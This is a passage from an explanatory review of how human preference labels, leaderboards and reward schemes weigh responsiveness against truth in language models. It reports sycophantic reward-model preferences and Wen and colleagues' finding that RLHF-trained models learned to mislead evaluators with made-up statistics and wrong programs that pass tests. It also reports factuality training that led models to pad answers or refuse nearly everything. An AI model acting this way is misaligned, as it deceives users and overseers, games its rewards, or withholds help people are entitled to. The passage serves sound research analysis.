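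The reward model behind Claude 2 was less reliable, preferring the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, because the bare correction gave no reasons. The model usually preferred the helpful correction to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Anthropic trained the model on judgments from both people and AI, so its choices do not directly show what people prefer.

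### Features that researchers did not choose in advance

Sharma and colleagues could only find preferences they had thought to ask about. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead looked for features automatically. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then described each difference using about four of 32 possible features.

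A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature was especially strong. Movva and colleagues tested each description on 300 other pairs and dropped the features whose descriptions did not fit. They then estimated how each remaining feature affected the win rate when the answers were equally long.

They applied this method to seven datasets. One was Community Alignment, in which a single model wrote four answers to each prompt that reflected different values. These are some of the results:

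| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
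| Community Alignment | Gives a direct, on-topic answer | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The change is an answer's win rate when it shows the feature more than its rival does, minus its win rate when the rival shows it more. A change of −14 could be a drop from 57% to 43%, for example. Sharma and colleagues measured the change from an even split, so their largest effect of six points would be 12 points on this scale.

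Most of the features in the table concern responsiveness, including the one about sustainability. When someone asked for help building a website, the rejected answer began by discussing the environmental impact of being online. Raters probably disliked such answers because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre.

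The study provides much less evidence about truth, because Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. They thought correctness might dominate the labels for these prompts and that embeddings were unlikely to capture it. For instance, if the question were when the Berlin Wall fell, the answers "On 9 November 1987" and "On 9 November 1989" would have very similar embeddings. The filter kept ambiguous cases, but it would probably have removed this question.

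The feature behind the 14-point loss covers both answers that admit ignorance and answers that avoid the question, so the loss does not show that raters prefer a false answer to an honest "I don't know". Raters may also see less reason for a model to be uncertain when a prompt has no single correct answer.

Refusals have a 31-point loss in Arena. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had complied, and users mostly chose the answer that gave them what they wanted. Those votes reflect a choice between responsiveness and safety, so this loss also isn't mainly about truth.

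Neutral or noncommittal replies lost only two points in the fuller list of Arena features in the 2025 version of the paper (Movva, Milli and colleagues). Arena users may mind an open refusal more than a vague reply, although the two probably came in response to different kinds of request.

Movva and colleagues created the embeddings from the answers alone, so their method can identify an answer that sounds evasive but may miss one that confidently answers the wrong question. For example, "The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961" seems direct to someone who has not read the question. The method could detect the sustainability feature because many of the off-topic answers happened to mention the same subject.

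Each regression also contained only one feature and the difference in length, so a feature's effect includes the effects of anything else that tends to accompany it.

The features predicted the labels much better in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Arena, the features scored 0.700, close to the 0.716 of a reward model trained on the labels. In HH-RLHF, they scored only 0.587, compared with 0.789 for the reward model. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may come from whether each answer was correct for its prompt.

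A model can predict preference labels well without any feature that measures truth. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF that scored below 0.74 on the same metric. Adding features for length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best score to 0.84. Some of these features may be related to truth, so the higher score does not show that raters ignored it.

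*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferences of people and 32 language models in real conversations. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own views and disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. Advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo emphasised correctness more.

These findings about people are consistent with the weight for agreement in Sharma and colleagues' study and the losses for expressing uncertainty in HH-RLHF. The comparison with language models is harder to interpret because, if one model identifies the errors and a similar one chooses between the answers, both may make the same mistakes. That would exaggerate how much correctness affects the second model's choices.

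### Ratings from PRISM

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings of answers to opening prompts. They used linear regression, which gives weights in points on PRISM's scale of 1 to 100. They compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

| Feature | How Chen and colleagues measured it | Rating points per standard deviation |
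|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the prompt | +3.69 |
| Formatting | Lists, headings and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of defects such as repetition or a cut-off ending | +1.58 |
| Caution | Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusal | Phrases that refuse or disclaim, such as reminders that the model is an AI | −2.14 |

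The weight for relevance shows that people gave higher ratings to answers whose content was closer to the prompt. This closeness is only a rough measure of responsiveness. "The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961" would probably score well for similarity to "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" because both are about the Wall and a date. The correct answer, "1989", might score lower because it is so short.

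Chen and colleagues represented factual and informative content by counting numbers and capitalised words, excluding the first word of each sentence. So the false sentence "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1987" gets the same score as the true version with 1989. None of their features measured whether an answer was true, and they say independent annotation would be needed to find out how well the features capture correctness.

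Participants had rated how factual and informative they found their favourite opening answer, which gives a measure of perceived truthfulness. Longer answers received higher ratings, while the count of numbers and capitalised words made almost no difference. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers similarly rated long correct answers as more accurate than short ones. But the rating of favourite opening answers also covered informativeness, and longer answers may really have been more informative.

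Length and relevance also mattered later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model. In these comparisons, length added 1.84 points per standard deviation and relevance added 1.12, so differences between strong and weak models cannot fully explain the results.

The weights also depended on the conversation, which a single average for the whole dataset does not show. On controversial topics, the weight for length was 1.68 points higher and the weight for relevance was 1.43 points lower.

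### Stated priorities and ratings

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who said a quality was important gave higher ratings to answers that had it. They first measured the qualities with features of the text, such as similarity to the prompt for helpfulness. When a participant's stated priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight for the matching feature was higher by an average of 0.09 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

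Chen and colleagues then measured the same qualities using other participants' opinions of each model. If people act on their priorities, those who care most about factuality should give higher ratings to models that others consider factual. This time, the average effect was 0.93 points. It fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, so a general preference for good models does not explain the original effect.

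Most of the text features probably did not measure what people meant by qualities such as factuality, which would explain why people's stated priorities seemed to have little to do with their ratings when only those features were used. Other participants' opinions may also have worked better because averaging them over many people reduces random error.

Those opinions still measure perceived truthfulness. If a model's errors sound convincing, people may consider it factual, and those who care most about truth may then rate it especially highly.

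Participants' specific requests were a better guide than their general priorities to the features they rewarded. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Participants' priorities among the seven general qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

### What the studies measured

| Study | Measure of responsiveness | Measure of truth | What the results can show |
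|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | Scores from a language model for features such as relevance | Factuality score from the same model | Raters favour answers that seem factual to the model |
| Sharma and colleagues, regression | GPT-4's choice of the more relevant answer | GPT-4's choice of the more truthful answer | Apparent truth and agreement with the user both help an answer win |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | None; both replies address the user's claim | Misconceptions that researchers had collected and checked | People usually prefer a helpful correction, but less reliably when the error is harder to recognise |
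| Movva and colleagues | Features such as refusing, deflecting or answering directly | None; most prompts with objectively correct answers removed | Raters often reject answers that do not engage with the request |
| Chen and colleagues | Similarity between answer and prompt | None; only perceived factuality | Longer answers and answers closer to the prompt get higher ratings |

Only the misconceptions test measured truth without relying mainly on a language model or on raters' impressions of the answers, but it did not vary responsiveness. These studies therefore cannot show how much truth raters would give up for a more responsive answer.

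Researchers would need to check the facts in a sample of answer pairs to estimate how much existing labels reward truth. If true answers win 60% of the pairs that differ in truth, about 195 such pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the 5% significance level. If only 30% of all pairs differ in truth, researchers would have to check about 650 pairs to find those 195. They would need to check more pairs to study the ones in which one answer is true and the other is responsive.

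A checked sample can also help correct a language model's scores for the rest of the dataset. Let $q$ be the share of checked pairs in which the model identifies the true answer, and $m$ the share of all such pairs in which raters choose the answer it marks as true. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' choices, the real win rate of true answers is

$$v = \frac{m - (1 - q)}{2q - 1}$$

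In the earlier example with unrelated mistakes, $q$ was 0.75 and $m$ was 0.65, so the formula gives the correct win rate of 80%. In the example with shared mistakes, $m$ was 0.90 and the formula gives 130%, which is impossible. Shared mistakes will not always produce an impossible result, so researchers should also compare how often raters choose the true answer in checked pairs that the model scored correctly and in those it scored wrongly. In the shared-mistakes example, raters choose the true answer 90% of the time when the model is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong.

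## Combining the two judgments in rankings and training

Preference labels already combine responsiveness and truthfulness, but nobody decided how much each should count. A developer who scores the two separately has to decide, because a leaderboard needs a single order and most training methods need a single number. Different rules for combining the scores can rank different answers highest.

### Four rules and three answers

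Suppose that three answers to the same question have these scores, out of a maximum of 1:

| Answer | Responsiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A: addresses the whole question but makes several errors | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B: addresses part of the question and makes few errors | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C: "I don't know" | 0 | 1.0 |

C gets full marks for truth because it asserts nothing false, as in TruthfulQA. Each answer wins under at least one rule:

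| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 for responsiveness and 0.7 for truth | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | A |
| Responsiveness of at least 0.5, then truth | 0.6 | 0.9 | Excluded | B |
| Strict priority for truth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | C |

A weighted sum makes the trade-off explicit, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them. Here A wins if truth gets less than about 57% of the weight, B wins between 57% and 86%, and C wins above that. But the sum gives truth the same credit in every answer, even one that has nothing to do with the question.

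Multiplying the scores avoids this, because an answer that scores zero on either quality gets zero overall. If responsiveness is the share of the question that an answer addresses, and errors are equally likely in every part, the product is the share of the question that gets a true answer. That share is 60% for A and 54% for B.

But the product treats a false answer to part of the question as no worse than a missing one. A gives false information about 40% of the question, and B about only 6%. If each false part does $k$ times as much harm as a true part does good, the answers are worth

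$$A = 0.60 - 0.40k \qquad B = 0.54 - 0.06k \qquad C = 0$$

B overtakes A once $k$ exceeds about 0.18, and "I don't know" becomes the best answer once $k$ exceeds 9. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, $k$ is zero. For a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, $k$ could be far above 9.

A minimum suits a quality that matters only up to a point. Setting one for responsiveness stops an abstention from winning, but does not let a thorough answer make up for its errors. However, an answer just below the minimum gets no credit, while one just above it competes on equal terms with a complete answer. A minimum can also apply to truth. Choosing the most responsive answer with a truth score of at least 0.8 selects B, but raising the minimum to 0.95 leaves only C.

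Strict priority for truthfulness uses responsiveness only to break ties. This makes sense if any error would be serious and the person can get the answer elsewhere. It avoids deciding how much responsiveness is worth a given loss of truthfulness, but even the smallest difference in truthfulness outweighs any difference in responsiveness. InstructGPT's rule for final evaluations was less strict, since a much more helpful answer could win despite being slightly less truthful. The result also depends on how graders score abstentions. If they record "no claims" for C instead of 1.0, strict priority selects B.

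### Excluding answers that do not address the request

If a ranking counts only errors, a model can do well by writing short, evasive answers. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, addressed this problem with a minimum standard of responsiveness. Their test, from Google, has 1,719 prompts, each with a document and a request that a model must answer using only that document. Three language models judge every answer in two ways:

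- **Eligibility:** whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. An answer is ineligible only if all three judges reject it.
- **Grounding:** whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim is enough for an answer to fail.

An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate even if the document supports all of it. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This is consistent with the company's report but gives no reasons.

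Excluding ineligible answers lowered the models' scores only slightly, by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points when averaged over the judges. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gap between the two models was smaller than the margin of error both before and after the exclusion, so the change of leader may not mean much.

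The effect may have been small because the filter was lenient. On a separate set of 450 answers, the individual judges apparently missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. Requiring all three to agree that an answer is ineligible lets even more through. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding. Grounding measures whether the document supports an answer, so an answer that repeats an error in the document still passes.

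*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the exclusion step but used newer judges, and it added three more tests. In the test of questions about images, an answer must cover the essential facts on a list that people wrote in advance and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge.

| Model | Covers the essential facts | No contradictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
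| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

Requiring answers to be both responsive and truthful prevents a model from doing well through caution or thoroughness alone, but it treats small and large errors alike. One answer covered all four essential facts about a mural but failed because it said the artist's name was in white when it was in black.

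In another of the tests, models answer short factual questions from memory, and the treatment of abstentions affects the ranking. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%, so o3 comes out ahead on simple accuracy. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, and was right more often when it did answer (64.3% against 58.2%). Cheng and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of these two kinds of accuracy:

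$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy} \times \text{accuracy when attempted}}{\text{accuracy} + \text{accuracy when attempted}}$$

GPT-5 leads on this measure, 59.7 to 57.6. Like a product, the harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model cannot score well by answering only a few easy questions.

### Adding fact-checks to Arena's votes

The FACTS tests rely on automated judges for both qualities. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines automated fact-checks with its users' votes. Arena acknowledges that votes may not always reflect factuality, because checking claims by hand is slow. The process has four steps:

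1. Arena takes a random sample of the comparisons on which users have voted.
2. It splits both answers into claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. A president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
3. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already verified.
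4. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the average probabilities for the two answers, the factual result for A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t_A - t_B)/\tau}}$$

A result of 0.5 is a tie. Arena chose the constant $\tau$ so that the factual results vary as much as the votes do. It then fits a single Bradley–Terry score for each model by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, apart from a small technical adjustment:

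$$\text{loss} = (1 - w) \times \text{loss on votes} + w \times \text{loss on factual results}$$

The default value of $w$ is 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), users see this ranking only if they switch it on.

When one answer abstains and the other makes checkable claims, the factual result is a tie if those claims are true on the whole, and a loss for the answer that made them if they are false. An abstention therefore never loses on facts, and Arena relies on the votes to penalise models that abstain too often.

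Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 comparisons between models with web search. About 87% of the claims in the text comparisons were true. The models that users liked most tended to lose points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. Across all models, scores based on votes had only a weak positive correlation with scores based on facts.

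Arena says that, at the default weight, a model that is not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". Whether this is true depends on how far the model leads in the votes. Suppose there are only two models, one of which wins 60% of the votes, and that each loss is an average over its comparisons. The fitted chance of winning is then a weighted average of the two results. If the popular model's average factual result is 35%, its overall figure is

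$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.35 \approx 0.54$$

It would still rank first. Its factual result would have to fall below 20% for it to lose the lead.

The weight on facts also differs from the weight on truth in the invented example, because votes reflect more than responsiveness. They depend partly on truth, since some voters notice errors, and on length and tone. Arena averages over all the checkable claims in an answer, so a model can raise its factual score by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Voters would have to penalise this padding, but people often prefer longer answers.

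### Surge AI's criticism

Some critics think that Arena's votes are too unreliable to use. Surge AI, which sells expert ratings of model answers, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has almost twice the area.

In another example, which involves a false premise, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. Surge AI reports that the winning answer offered a five-year plan with sample portfolios and invented figures for real companies. The losing answer said the goal was impossible because it required a ten-million-fold return. That correction was both responsive and true, so the user did not have to choose between the two qualities. The user may have believed the plan or just enjoyed it.

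The 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. It is also much higher than the rate of disagreement between users and careful experts found by Chiang and colleagues, who run Arena. Each organisation has an interest in its own result. Surge AI also runs a rival leaderboard, Antidote, where experts grade answers to questions from their own work, sometimes spending hours on one answer.

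Antidote's experts should miss fewer errors than casual voters. But they judge which answer they would still be glad to have a month later, which again combines truth and usefulness in one judgment. If an expert prefers an incomplete answer to a slightly inaccurate one, the ranking does not show how much weight the expert gave to truth and how much to usefulness.

Arena, then called LMArena, argued in a post that human preferences are essential because they are subjective, diverse and complex, and that everyone should be able to contribute. Arena also says that rewarding style is reasonable, because good communication matters in a conversation. It partly concedes Surge AI's point with its factuality ranking, which would be unnecessary if voters reliably noticed errors. But better fact-checking would not show whether an answer was what the user wanted.

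### Separate rewards in training

A ranking only orders finished models, but a reward used in training also changes what a model writes, so the model may learn to exploit any weakness in the reward. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual single reward with three.

They used ambiguous factual questions, each with passages containing the relevant information. Instead of only choosing the better answer, workers marked the exact words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and those that were false or that the passages did not support. They also noted missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each kind of problem and combined the results:

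$$\text{reward} = 0.3 \sum \text{relevance} + 0.5 \sum \text{facts} + 0.3 \times \text{completeness}$$

The relevance score is +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, and the factual score is +1 or −1 for each whole sentence. The model receives each reward at the point in the answer it applies to. In one example, an answer begins with the false statement that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, followed by the correct statement that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for its error, while the second earns 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy. A single score for the whole answer would not show which sentence was wrong.

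In a human evaluation of answers to 200 questions, the model trained with three rewards made fewer factual errors and fewer errors of relevance or coherence than one trained on ordinary preferences. Training on ordinary preferences had reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. In overall comparisons, workers preferred the three-reward model's answer 30.5% of the time and the other model's 24.5%, and the remaining 45% were ties.

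Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance and left the other two weights unchanged. The reward models themselves produced these scores, so they are less reliable than the human evaluation:

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
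| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

A higher weight on relevance made answers more direct but less accurate. More than 80% of the factual errors were in direct answers to the question rather than in background information. A model with a low weight on relevance wrote longer answers and took more from the passages, which raised the share of accurate sentences without necessarily making the direct answer more reliable. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward completely, the model copied long stretches of the passages. When they removed the factual reward instead, it answered directly but invented much more.

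### Approval can rise without correctness

Training on ordinary approval carries a different risk, which is that it can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

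The researchers trained two models for the reading task, one with a reward model based on Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, which resembled the checks people had used in a pilot study. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

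| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on either task. With the reward from Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that evaluators detected fell from at most 53% to at most 30%. These are upper limits because they include cases where evaluators withheld approval because they were unsure. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

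The trained models' errors were harder to find. One model made up statistics to support its choice, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The models' programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

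The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But the study provides good evidence about truth in particular, because every answer to a reading question gave one of the two options and an argument for it. A decline in responsiveness therefore probably does not explain why approval rose so much more than correctness.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

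Automated fact-checking lets developers reward truth without relying on human approval. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, its reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \times \text{preferred}$$

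The first term rewards precision, the share of claims that are true, and the second rewards detail. In the third, "preferred" is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The researchers included detail because an answer with one correct fact has the same precision as an answer with 50, and a single fact is much easier to get right. They added the comparison with the original model because an answer can be precise and detailed but off topic. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

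Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested different combinations of these terms on a model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's, and the table shows averages over six sets of questions.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
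| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made these answers less relevant, and adding a reward for detail made this worse. Precision alone did not make the answers thin, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that it has done so in other work. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because a single true claim earns 1/2 while 50 true claims earn 50/51. The paper's main model was rewarded only for precision and relevance. A higher weight on detail produced many more true claims, but GPT-4o preferred those answers less than half the time.

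Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods of training for factuality, including that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and none matched its published results in full. With Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, precision on requests for biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and answers became less detailed. However, the reproduction used a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small part of the model, so longer training might have worked better.

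They then compared all five methods on one base model and looked for true claims that did not address the prompt. With the Chen–Kulikov method, 36% of the biographies contained such claims, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote long answers. The reward therefore did not necessarily cause the problem, but it did rise with the number of irrelevant claims, because the relevance term was too weak to cancel the gain from precision.

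Leaving irrelevant claims out of the count lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied requests. These drops are probably overestimates, because Amatya and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that only 55% of the claims removed by the automatic relevance filter were irrelevant.

Another of the five methods, KnowRL, shows how a reward can set the point at which a model should abstain. It gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of

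$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

This is more than 1 only if $p$ is above two thirds, so a model that maximises the reward should decline whenever it is less sure than that. In practice, Amatya and colleagues found that models trained with the published learning rate, or without a preliminary training stage, refused nearly everything.

A third method, FAITH, gave credit to short answers that matched a reference. On biographies, its model had the highest precision (37.4%) but averaged only 0.6 claims per answer.

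*Learning to Reason for Factuality* judges relevance on the full answer, including claims that may be false. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) first removes claims to which the model gives low confidence scores, then has a language model judge whether the remaining answer is relevant. An answer that addresses the question only through doubtful claims would lose its credit for relevance. Two other terms reward verifiable claims and claims that match the model's own reasoning. None of these three terms checks whether a claim is true, so training needs something else to make the confidence scores accurate.

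### Who should decide how much truth counts

These methods leave open whether users should decide how much accuracy matters. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that users should not. They propose training a model to solve the user's problem as well as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Success at the task cannot make up for breaking a limit. For instance, a model may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer testimonial. If no answer satisfies all the limits, the model should refuse.

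Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people say they want accuracy but approve of answers that match what they already believe. For example, people in rich countries tend to underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, so a model trained on their approval could learn to repeat the mistake. Kazeev and Phan would instead test accuracy using forecasts and measures of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They would still let users choose language and tone, and settle value questions on which reasonable people disagree.

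The case for leaving the decision to users is that they know why they asked. A date that is wrong by two years may be harmless for one user but ruin another's museum caption. A strict minimum for truth could also rule out useful answers, as in the invented example, where a minimum of 0.95 left only "I don't know".

Automated fact-checkers also make mistakes. In Amatya and colleagues' sample, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers. A strict limit based on such a tool would block many true claims, especially about obscure subjects.

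Kazeev and Phan's argument is strongest on how to measure truth. Users' approval is poor evidence that a claim is true, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training models on that approval makes it worse evidence. The argument is weaker on how much truth should count, because the harm an error does depends on how the person will use the answer. Users can weigh that harm against an answer's other qualities only if they know about the error. Even when they knew a reply was false, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' participants usually preferred it to an admission of ignorance if nothing depended on the answer. Training on such choices could lead a model to invent answers for people who would act on them.

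A leaderboard can let readers choose how much weight to give truth, as Arena does, but a developer training a model usually has to choose one weight for everybody. Wu and colleagues suggest offering different users models with different balances, but their most direct model also had the highest share of sentences with factual errors (24%, compared with 14% for the least direct). A user who asked only for shorter, more relevant answers could therefore get less accurate ones without knowing it, unless the developer set a minimum for accuracy.
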